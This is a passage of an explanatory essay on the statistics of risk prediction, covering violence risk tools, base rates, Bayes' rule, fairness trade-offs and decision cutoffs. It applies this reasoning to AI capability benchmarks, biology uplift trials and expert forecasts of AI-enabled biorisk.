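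A tool can also underestimate risk in a new setting. *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* (Lamsma, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested OxMIV, another Swedish tool, on 637 Dutch patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. OxMIV estimates the risk of a violent crime within one year, but the Dutch study counted any physical assault within three. Unsurprisingly, the tool's estimates were too low until the researchers refitted them.

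The paper nonetheless reports a reassuring ratio of 1.2 between predicted and observed events, but this ratio does not test the probabilities. The "predicted events" are the 73 patients whom OxMIV put at a risk of 5% or more, and the observed events are the 59 patients who became violent. The ratio would be the same whether OxMIV had put those 73 patients at 5% or at 90%.

### Groups with different base rates

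Researchers can recalibrate a tool separately for two groups so that a 60% score means a 60% probability in both. If one group has a higher base rate, the tool will still have different error rates for the two groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) prove versions of this result.

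In a hypothetical example, a tool rates everyone at either 60% or 20% risk, and both figures are exactly right in both groups. A parole board flags everyone rated at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 60% risk (flagged) | 50 people, 30 later violent | 25 people, 15 later violent |
| At 20% risk (cleared) | 50 people, 10 later violent | 75 people, 15 later violent |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
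| Violent people flagged | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Harmless people flagged | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to stay in prison as a harmless person in group B. This happens even though the board treats people at the same risk the same way, because more people in group A are at 60% risk, and 40% of the people at that risk are harmless.

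Chouldechova's version follows from counting the false alarms in two ways. If *p* is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

share of harmless people flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If the PPV and the sensitivity are the same in two groups but the base rate *p* differs, the false positive rate has to differ too. The board could bring the error rates closer together by using a different cutoff for each group, but then the risk among flagged people would differ between groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Otherwise, better data can't remove it, and someone has to decide whether equal PPVs or equal error rates matter more.

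The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Half of the largest models might have a dangerous capability, but only a tenth of the small specialised ones. If a test result meant the same probability of having the capability for both kinds, the test would generally have different error rates for each. It could miss a larger share of the dangerous small models than of the dangerous large ones.

### What a biology score says about an AI model

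A score on an AI benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) does not come with a probability of harm, as a VRAG score does. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That result alone does not show how much o3 would help a novice.

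Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on their testing, Anthropic used the experts' average of 22.1% on the virology test as a threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored above it, but so had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a test of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 and Sonnet 3.7 on 18, both well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable.

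Opus 4's average score on a set of questions about unusual biology was 0.45. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic relied on the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That is sensible for a novice, but an expert with a laboratory could check at least some of the answers, so the model's useful ability for that user may be closer to 0.81.

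The tools a model can use matter as well. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on LAB-Bench, another biology test, without search or bioinformatics tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) lets models use software on tasks that combine biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In a separate laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA.

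*ABC-Bench* also leaves out any question that a model refused to answer. This makes sense for measuring capability, because a determined user may get around a refusal, but the score then overstates what an ordinary user would get from the model.

Many of these tests are also saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

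### Trials with people

An uplift trial is a more direct way to learn what a benchmark score means in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, run for the nonprofit Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

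The researchers randomly assigned 76 of the novices to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. In August, they also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

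The more detailed results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It is most likely that AI helped modestly, but it may not have helped at all.

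The novices struggled to get good answers from the models and probably to recognise bad ones. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. A trained biologist might have got much more useful help from the same models. On the other hand, the study supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

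AI has made a much larger difference on work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and tasks. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background and programming skills did the computing tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A novice can do well on a written test by passing on the model's answers, which isn't possible when the task is to keep cells alive.

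Trials in which people write plans have also found larger effects than the laboratory trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, wrote much better plans with far fewer critical failures. But each group had only 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), so one or two unusually able people could have changed its average considerably.

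Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift. Everyone, including those without AI, did surprisingly well at the basic procedures it tested, so a model had little room to help.

In another series of trials, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the results for three models. Dividing each score by the reported uplift gives the approximate score of the group without AI.

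| Model and release date | Score with AI | Score without AI | Uplift | Average critical failures with AI, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 times | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 times | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal, and Opus 4.5 came just under it. The result depended heavily on the comparison group. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time probably helped the people without AI as well. Against the earlier group without AI, Opus 4.5's uplift would have been 2.4. That comparison is unfair because the people using Opus 4.5 also had longer, but it shows that an uplift of 2 does not have a fixed meaning.

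Opus 4.5 could nearly double people's scores without enabling any of them to make the virus. Anthropic notes that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and the plans written with Opus 4.5 had almost six on average.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of a newer model, Beam. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Even a large trial of this kind would measure only how much Beam adds to what people can already get from Kimi K3. If both models helped novices enormously and about equally, Beam's measured uplift would be close to zero.

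*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls for new randomised trials about every six months to check benchmarks against what people can do, much as Fazel and colleagues checked OxRec against Dutch criminal records. After enough trials, evaluators could say how much help models with a given score had provided in the past. But such trials are slow. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. According to the essay, nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

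### Expert estimates of the risk

Even a perfect uplift trial would not measure how likely an attack is. With no past cases to count, researchers have asked experts to estimate the likelihood. For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

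The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

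The experts also thought that the same capability could carry very different risks depending on the safeguards in place. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4%, if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

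Estimates of the risk do not seem to have risen after o3 matched the virologists, although the first group's forecasts implied that they would rise to about 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters after August 2025, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the participants were different and the new question also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Some of the new participants may not have known about o3's result. People may also find a high test score more alarming when they imagine it than when a model achieves it.

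Parry and colleagues also asked their participants to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Participants overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory, whereas most people in the earlier survey had underestimated how fast its test scores would rise. Both mistakes matter to a developer who asks experts where to put a threshold.

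Of the 77 participants, 65 answered again after learning the results, and their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell slightly, to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a new trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. Estimated risk therefore grows much less than laboratory success. This may be partly because the question included accidental releases, many of which would not involve novices using AI.

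GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert test results into estimated deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave their own estimates alongside the author's. Setting out the calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the inputs still depend on judgement.

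Expert judgements of this kind vary widely. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of participants put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A year without such an outbreak would be only weak evidence for 0.005% over 1%, because both estimates imply at least a 99% chance of no outbreak.

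## What is a warning worth when the feared event is rare?

When the feared event is rare, most warnings are false alarms, even if they come from a good test. Anyone who acts on a warning therefore needs to know the base rate as well as the test's accuracy.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose that a share *p* of a group will become violent. The violent people whom a test flags make up sensitivity × *p* of the whole group. The harmless people it flags make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the violent share of everyone flagged:

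PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applied to a test. An instrument with an AUC of 0.70 can have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 46%. If assessors used it on 100,000 people, the results would depend heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Flagged and later violent | Flagged but harmless | PPV | Negative predictive value |
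|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 19,200 | 41,040 | 32% | 88% |
| 4% | 3,200 | 51,840 | 5.8% | 98.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 53,946 | 0.15% | 99.96% |

The top rate is the share of people in the 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues who offended over about four years. The 4% rate, which Ogonah and colleagues cite from an earlier meta-analysis, is a yearly rate of violent reoffending after discharge from secure hospitals. The bottom rate is hypothetical. The instrument flags 80% of the violent people at each rate, but the share of its warnings that are correct falls from about one in three at the top rate to one in 675 at the bottom.

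The length of the forecast period matters for the same reason. If 4% of patients reoffend each year, about 15% will have done so after four years, and the PPV of the same flag rises from 6% to 21%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For this instrument the ratio is 0.80 / 0.54, or about 1.5, so odds of 1 to 24 become about 1 to 16. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be 24 at a base rate of 4%, and 999 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

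Raising the cutoff helps only a little. If the same instrument cleared 90% of the harmless people, its likelihood ratio would be about 3 and its PPV at a base rate of 4% would be 11%, but it would miss 71% of the violent people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on rare violence among released defendants, reports similar PPVs for an AUC of 0.70, about 25% when the base rate is 10% and about 10% when it is 3%.

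Even a test far better than any violence instrument would give mostly false warnings when the feared act is rare. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, and one person in 10,000 will commit the act. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who will do it and 9,999 who won't, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would, and they complained that researchers "virtually never" reported base rates. The instrument in the table fails their standard at all three rates. When 4% of people are violent, assuming that everyone is harmless would be right 96% of the time, while the instrument is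 right 47%. In general, a test makes fewer mistakes than clearing everyone only if its PPV is above 50%. But this standard gives a missed killing the same weight as a false alarm, which few people would accept.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues confusing sensitivity with predictive value. Doctors have made the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms that detect 80% of breast cancers and clear 90% of healthy women. Because 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Some doctors gave the sensitivity when asked for this figure.

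*Getting real about risk*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, describes a meta-analysis in which positive predictive value (PPV) varied greatly between studies and was most strongly associated with the base rate of violence in the group.

### When almost everyone is safe

A high negative predictive value can be just as misleading as a high sensitivity. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.96% of the people the instrument clears are harmless, but 99.9% would be harmless if assessors cleared people by tossing a coin. A more useful measure is how far the risk among cleared people falls below the base rate. Here it falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300, which is a real reduction but much less impressive than 99.96% sounds.

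Fazel and colleagues reported a lower figure for violence tools, 91%, but it is better evidence. Their other results imply that about a third of the people assessed were later violent, so clearing everyone would have been right only about two-thirds of the time.

PPV also needs to be compared with chance. A tool that flagged people at random would have a PPV equal to the base rate, so the violence tools' 41% is somewhat better than chance, although it is below half. *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, the National Elf Service's summary of that review, nevertheless describes the tools' PPV as no better than chance.

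### Homicides of strangers

People with psychosis very rarely kill strangers, but these killings have shaped mental health policy. After a patient killed Jonathan Zito at a London railway station, an inquiry recommended a formal risk assessment for every patient about to leave a psychiatric hospital.

Nielssen, Bourget and colleagues (2009), in *Homicide of Strangers by People with a Psychotic Illness*, pooled seven studies and estimated that one such homicide occurs per 14.3 million people a year. That is about one a year for every 140,000 patients if 1% of the population has a schizophrenia-related psychosis, or one for every 70,000 if only the 0.5% with schizophrenia itself are counted.

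Large and Nielssen (2011), in *Probability and loss*, calculated how often warnings would be right from an instrument with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. They chose these figures because no real instrument was likely to do as well. About one patient in ten commits a physical assault each year, so nearly a third of the instrument's warnings of assault would be right. About one patient in 10,000 with schizophrenia commits a homicide each year, so only one warning of homicide in 2,500 would be right.

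Large and Nielssen estimate that hospitals would have to detain 35,000 people with schizophrenia for a year to possibly prevent one homicide of a stranger. This figure matches the rate of one in 140,000, because a flag from their instrument multiplies the odds by four. With the rate of one in 70,000, the number would be about 17,500.

Newer data don't change the 35,000 figure much. *Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals* (Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues, 2026) found that 12.7% of homicides by psychotic people had stranger victims, compared with 9% in the 2009 study. If the yearly rate is higher in the same proportion, the figure falls to about 25,000. The individual studies ranged from 3.4% to 38.5%, so the 12.7% is uncertain.

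The psychiatrist Christopher Ryan did a similar calculation for all homicides, using an existing instrument from the MacArthur study of violence. The Mental Elf, a mental health blog, reports that hospitals would have to manage 4,117 high-risk patients for a year to try to prevent one homicide, while one in every 22,421 low-risk patients would kill. The instrument separated the groups well, since high-risk patients were more than five times as likely to kill, but 99.98% of them would not have killed anyone.

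An instrument also misses people who are never assessed. Nielssen and colleagues studied 42 people in four countries who had killed strangers while psychotic. Only 16 had ever been in a psychiatric hospital, so a perfect test of every patient leaving hospital would have missed at least the other 26.

Researchers could get more cases by studying a more common kind of violence, but the results may not apply to the rarer kind. Large and Nielssen point out that mania is associated with aggression and minor violence but not strongly with severe violence or homicide. An instrument that predicts hospital assaults well may therefore measure the wrong risk factors for homicide.

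### Tools for predicting terrorism

Researchers who study terrorism have almost no cases on which to test a prediction. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found 20 studies of six tools. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. In another review, Clesle and colleagues (2024) also found that data on predictive validity were rarely available.

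The TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) has the most evidence behind it. Across four studies and 238 people, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with extremist violence. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues treat that figure with caution because it is higher than those they give for the VRAG (about 0.48) and the Static-99R (about 0.38). All four studies used cases whose outcomes were already known. Someone who knows that a man carried out an attack may find more warning signs in his past than someone who doesn't.

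The number of false alarms is unknown. Only one of the 20 studies reported sensitivity and specificity, and it compared different types of attackers, such as bombers and shooters, with one another. Even studies that compare attackers with other people can make a tool look much more useful than it would be to the police. Suppose researchers use a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% to score 50 attackers and 50 people who never attacked anyone. In the study, 90% of its warnings would be right. If the police used it on a population in which one person in 10,000 will attack, about one warning in 1,100 would be right.

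This problem will be hard to solve by collecting more data. *The individual risk assessment of terrorism* judges it "highly unlikely" that anyone can validate a terrorism risk tool prospectively, and recommends comparing known terrorists with nonterrorists from the same populations. These comparisons could give a fair estimate of the tool's likelihood ratio, but the base rate would still have to come from another source.

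It is also unclear whether research on ordinary violence can fill the gap. *The individual risk assessment of terrorism* holds that many risk factors for ordinary violence are not risk factors for terrorism. But Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis in which psychological factors familiar from violence risk assessment predicted extremism.

Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, conclude that accurately predicting whether an individual will attack is probably impossible because the base rate is so low. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still think the tools are useful as checklists of things to ask about, but not as the sole basis for a security decision.

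### Two base rates for an AI model

The share of AI models that have a dangerous capability is very different from the share that will cause a catastrophe. A test result can therefore be good evidence of capability but poor evidence that harm will follow.

Many dangerous capabilities are probably common among current frontier models, since many of these models match or exceed experts on biology tests. Suppose half of the models a company tests have a certain capability, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, as in Large and Nielssen's example. Then 80% of positive results are correct. If 90% of the models have the capability, 97% of positive results are correct.

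When most models have the capability, negative results become the unreliable ones. If 90% of models have it, so do 69% of those that test negative. OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold when it can't rule that out. When the capability is this common, that practice is more reasonable than it would be for prisoners, since most prisoners a parole board can't clear are harmless.

The base rate of a capability can also change quickly. If 6% of new models have it one year and half have it the next, the PPV of the same test rises from 20% to 80%. Evaluators who relied on the first year's PPV would underestimate how likely a model that tested positive in the second year was to have the capability.

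Large and Nielssen note that doctors can check a suspicious chest X-ray with a biopsy, but that no diagnostic test exists for future behaviour. AI evaluators can follow up a doubtful positive result on a capability test in roughly the same way, by running an uplift trial, but they have no comparable test for whether the capability will lead to harm.

Low base rates can still cause trouble in capability testing when a model does something dangerous only occasionally. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) analyses tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, testers who make 1,000 attempts will find nothing 99% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes this model from a safe one. They would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

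A dangerous answer that the testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence. If their procedure produces a false finding 1% of the time, a finding multiplies the odds that the model has the flaw by about 100.

The chance of a catastrophe after a positive result has two parts:

P(catastrophe | flag) ≈ P(capability | flag) × P(catastrophe | capability)

The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by models without the capability, and it assumes that the test score doesn't help predict a catastrophe once the capability is known. Better capability tests can improve only P(capability | flag). Even if they raised it to 100%, the chance that a flagged model causes a catastrophe would still be small if very few capable models cause one.

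GovAI's report on bioterrorism gives a rough example in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. The report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

If 20 available models had this capability and contributed equally to the increase, each would add about one chance in 2,400 a year. If 80% of positive results were correct about the capability, a positive result would then imply about one chance in 2,900 of an epidemic a year. This is higher than Ryan's probability that a high-risk patient will commit a homicide, but nearly all such warnings would still not be followed by an epidemic.

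Sharing the risk equally is crude, because an attacker who can't use one model may turn to another. Developers often deal with this by estimating *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. It also notes that capability thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm is. A developer can therefore announce that a model has crossed a threshold without anyone knowing whether the chance of harm is one in 100 or one in a million.

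### Are thresholds useless if most warnings are false?

A threshold can be useful even if its PPV is so low that more than 99.9% of the models past it will never cause a catastrophe. As Large and Nielssen put it, risk is probability multiplied by loss, and whether to act also depends on the downsides of acting. *Danger Zone*, an article on counterterrorism, explains that in statistical decision theory, the risk of an action is the average loss that would follow from taking it.

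Locking up 35,000 people for a year to possibly save one life is clearly wrong, but offering each of them an extra appointment might not be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* therefore limits its argument to decisions that require high confidence about one person, such as preventive detention. It does not rule out using predictions for measures that leave people free.

For AI, the possible loss is much larger than one life. GovAI equates its estimated increase in risk with 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Divided equally among the 20 hypothetical models, that is $5 billion each. A model with an 80% chance of having the capability would carry an expected loss of $4 billion a year. A safeguard that halved this risk would be worth up to $2 billion a year, even though almost none of the models that received it would have led to an epidemic.

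A safeguard can also be too cheap for the threshold to matter. If half of all models have the capability, 20% of the models the test clears will have it. The same safeguard would then be worth up to $500 million a year on a cleared model. If it cost $100 million, the developer should use it whatever the test result. The test would affect the decision only if the safeguard cost between $500 million and $2 billion.

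These calculations depend on a probability that nobody can check against past cases. If the true increase in risk were one hundredth of GovAI's estimate, the safeguard would be worth at most $20 million a year on a flagged model, and paying $100 million for it would be a mistake.

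## Where should the cutoff go?

The cutoff should go at the probability where acting and not acting do equal harm on average. Researchers can work out how many people each cutoff would flag and how many of those people would be violent, but choosing a cutoff always involves a judgement about how many harmless people a parole board should be willing to detain to prevent one assault.

### The cost rule

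Suppose a prisoner has a probability *p* of becoming violent. If the board detains him and he would have been harmless, that is a false alarm, which counts as a cost of 1. If the board releases him and he becomes violent, that is a miss, which costs *R* times as much. Correct decisions cost nothing. Detaining him then has an average cost of 1 − *p*, and releasing him has an average cost of *p* × *R*. The board should detain him when

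*p* × *R* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1 and the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 20 times worse, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a board that holds this view should detain people who have a 95% chance of being harmless.

*R* should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If supervision stops half of the violence that would otherwise happen, *R* is roughly half as large as it would be if supervision stopped all of it. The harm from a false alarm also includes more than lost liberty. *Risky Business*, an article on the consequences of predicting violence, points out that a "high risk" label can stigmatise a person.

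The rule gives a probability, and an assessor still has to turn it into a score. Take the instrument with an AUC of 0.70 and bell-shaped scores, in a group where 24% will be violent. The odds of violence before anyone looks at a score are 24 to 76, or 0.32. With an *R* of 5, the board should act when the odds are above 1 to 5, or 0.20. The cutoff therefore goes at the score that is 0.63 times as common among violent people as among everyone else, because 0.32 × 0.63 is 0.20. That score is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average for harmless people. The same steps give the best cutoff for other values of *R*:

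| *R* | Act above a probability of | Future offenders flagged | Everyone else flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 2.8 | 26% | 58% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 84% | 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 97% | 88% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 99.8% | 98% |

With an *R* of 5, the best available cutoff flags 84% of future offenders and 60% of everyone else. With an *R* of 20, the board flags nearly everyone, so it might as well not use the instrument. A weak instrument is useful only to people whose *R* falls in a fairly narrow range.

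The best cutoff also depends on the base rate. If only 4% of the group will be violent and *R* is still 5, the best cutoff is so high that it flags only 4% of future offenders and 0.6% of everyone else. If a hospital with a 4% base rate used the 24% group's cutoff, it would be treating a miss as 38 times worse than a false alarm, probably without its staff knowing.

Since people disagree about *R*, *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposes judging a tool at every plausible cutoff instead of one. At each cutoff probability *t*, the tool's *net benefit* is the number of true positives per person assessed minus the number of false positives per person assessed, with the false positives weighted by *t* / (1 − *t*). At a cutoff of 17% the weight is one fifth, so in a group of 100 the instrument's 20.1 true positives and 45.4 false positives give a net benefit of 11.0 true positives.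 Flagging all 100 people gives 24 − 76/5, or 8.8, and flagging nobody gives zero. Compared with flagging everyone, using the instrument is therefore equivalent to finding 2.2 more true positives per 100 people with no more false positives. A decision curve plots these figures for a range of cutoffs. Unlike an AUC, it shows where a tool is worth using, which is only where the tool's net benefit is higher than that of flagging everyone and that of flagging nobody.

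### How judges, officials and legislators have chosen

Laws on committing people to psychiatric hospitals rarely set a numerical cutoff for the risk of harm. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* gives examples of the wording: most American states ask whether the person is "dangerous", the American Psychiatric Association proposed "likely to cause harm to others", and the American Bar Association recommended "substantial risk" for people acquitted as insane. A judge could read any of these as a 10% or a 60% chance of harm.

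In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, Monahan and Silver asked 26 judges how high the risk of violence had to be before they would order short-term commitment of someone as a danger to others. The judges chose from five risk classes in the MacArthur study, in which the rates of violence after discharge were 1%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 76%. The typical judge chose the 26% class as the cutoff, which implies an *R* of about 2.8.

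That figure is imprecise. A judge who would commit someone at 26% but not at 8% could have a threshold anywhere in between, so *R* could be as high as 11.5. The options offered may also have influenced the answers. Experiments in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* found that people's estimates of the probability of violence depended strongly on the response scale the researchers gave them. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* instead worked backwards from people's attitudes to the two kinds of mistake. Its two pilot studies found a broad range of views, so the recommended cutoff may depend heavily on who is asked.

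The usefulness of a 26% threshold also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities a court compares with it. Suppose a court in Zurich had used it with the VRAG and believed the percentages from the Canadian development sample. The court would have flagged the 133 men who scored 0 or more, 32 of whom reoffended. With *R* at 2.8, each miss counts as 2.8 false alarms, so its 101 false alarms and five misses would have been equivalent to 115 false alarms, compared with 104 for flagging nobody. With the rates that Rossegger and colleagues actually found in Zurich, only the 49 men who scored 14 or more would have been above 26%, and the total would have been 84. (That total is slightly optimistic, because the rates come from the same men.) With the Canadian percentages, using the VRAG would have been worse than flagging nobody, even though it ranked the men reasonably well.

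Philadelphia's probation department chose its *R* before it had a tool, deciding that a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting forecast of who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The researchers used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from random samples of past cases and combines their predictions by vote. They gave extra weight to the rare cases in which someone was charged, until the forecast made about ten false alarms for every miss.

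But making ten false alarms for every miss is not the same as treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Of 30,000 people, 322 later faced such a charge. The forecast flagged 137 of them and missed 185, with 1,764 false alarms. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, these errors add up to 1,764 + 1,850, or 3,614. Flagging nobody would have missed all 322, for a total of 3,220. By the department's own stated values, the forecast was therefore worse than flagging nobody, and it would be better only if *R* was above about 13. The officials might well have accepted 13, since a flag meant closer supervision and not prison. Still, the forecast didn't make the trade-off they had asked for, which they could have noticed by doing this calculation from the table.

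*A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment* (Monahan, 2006) reviews the commitment of "sexually violent predators", for which Virginia wrote a cutoff score into statute. From 2003, the law required prison officials to refer men nearing release after certain sexual offences if they scored 4 or more on the RRASOR, a four-item actuarial instrument. A referral led to a clinical evaluation and possibly a court hearing, so a high score alone could not keep anyone locked up.

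A low score could end the process, though. In the RRASOR's development samples, about a third of the men who scored 4 and about a quarter of those who scored 3 had sexually reoffended within five years. A cutoff of 4 is high for a first stage. A screening cutoff should normally be lower than the cutoff for the final decision, because clinicians and judges can correct a false alarm later but never see the men the screen misses.

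In 2006 Virginia's legislature replaced the RRASOR with the Static-99, set the cutoff at a score of 5, and added many offences to the list that made a prisoner eligible. Referrals rose sharply, but because the changes came at once, it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the new cutoff. A score written into law can also go out of date. The Static-99's developers later changed how it scores age, so a 5 on the revised version does not mean quite the same as a 5 on the version the legislature chose.

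### Scores close to the cutoff

Even a well-chosen cutoff treats people just above and just below it differently, though their scores may differ only by chance. The hypothetical man who scored 21 on the VRAG was at the bottom of bin 8, which has a reoffending rate of 76%. If a second assessor had scored his alcohol problems one point lower, he would have been in bin 7, where the rate is 55%.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). The Court had ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability. Florida's courts considered other evidence of disability only if a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row for murder, had a score of 71.

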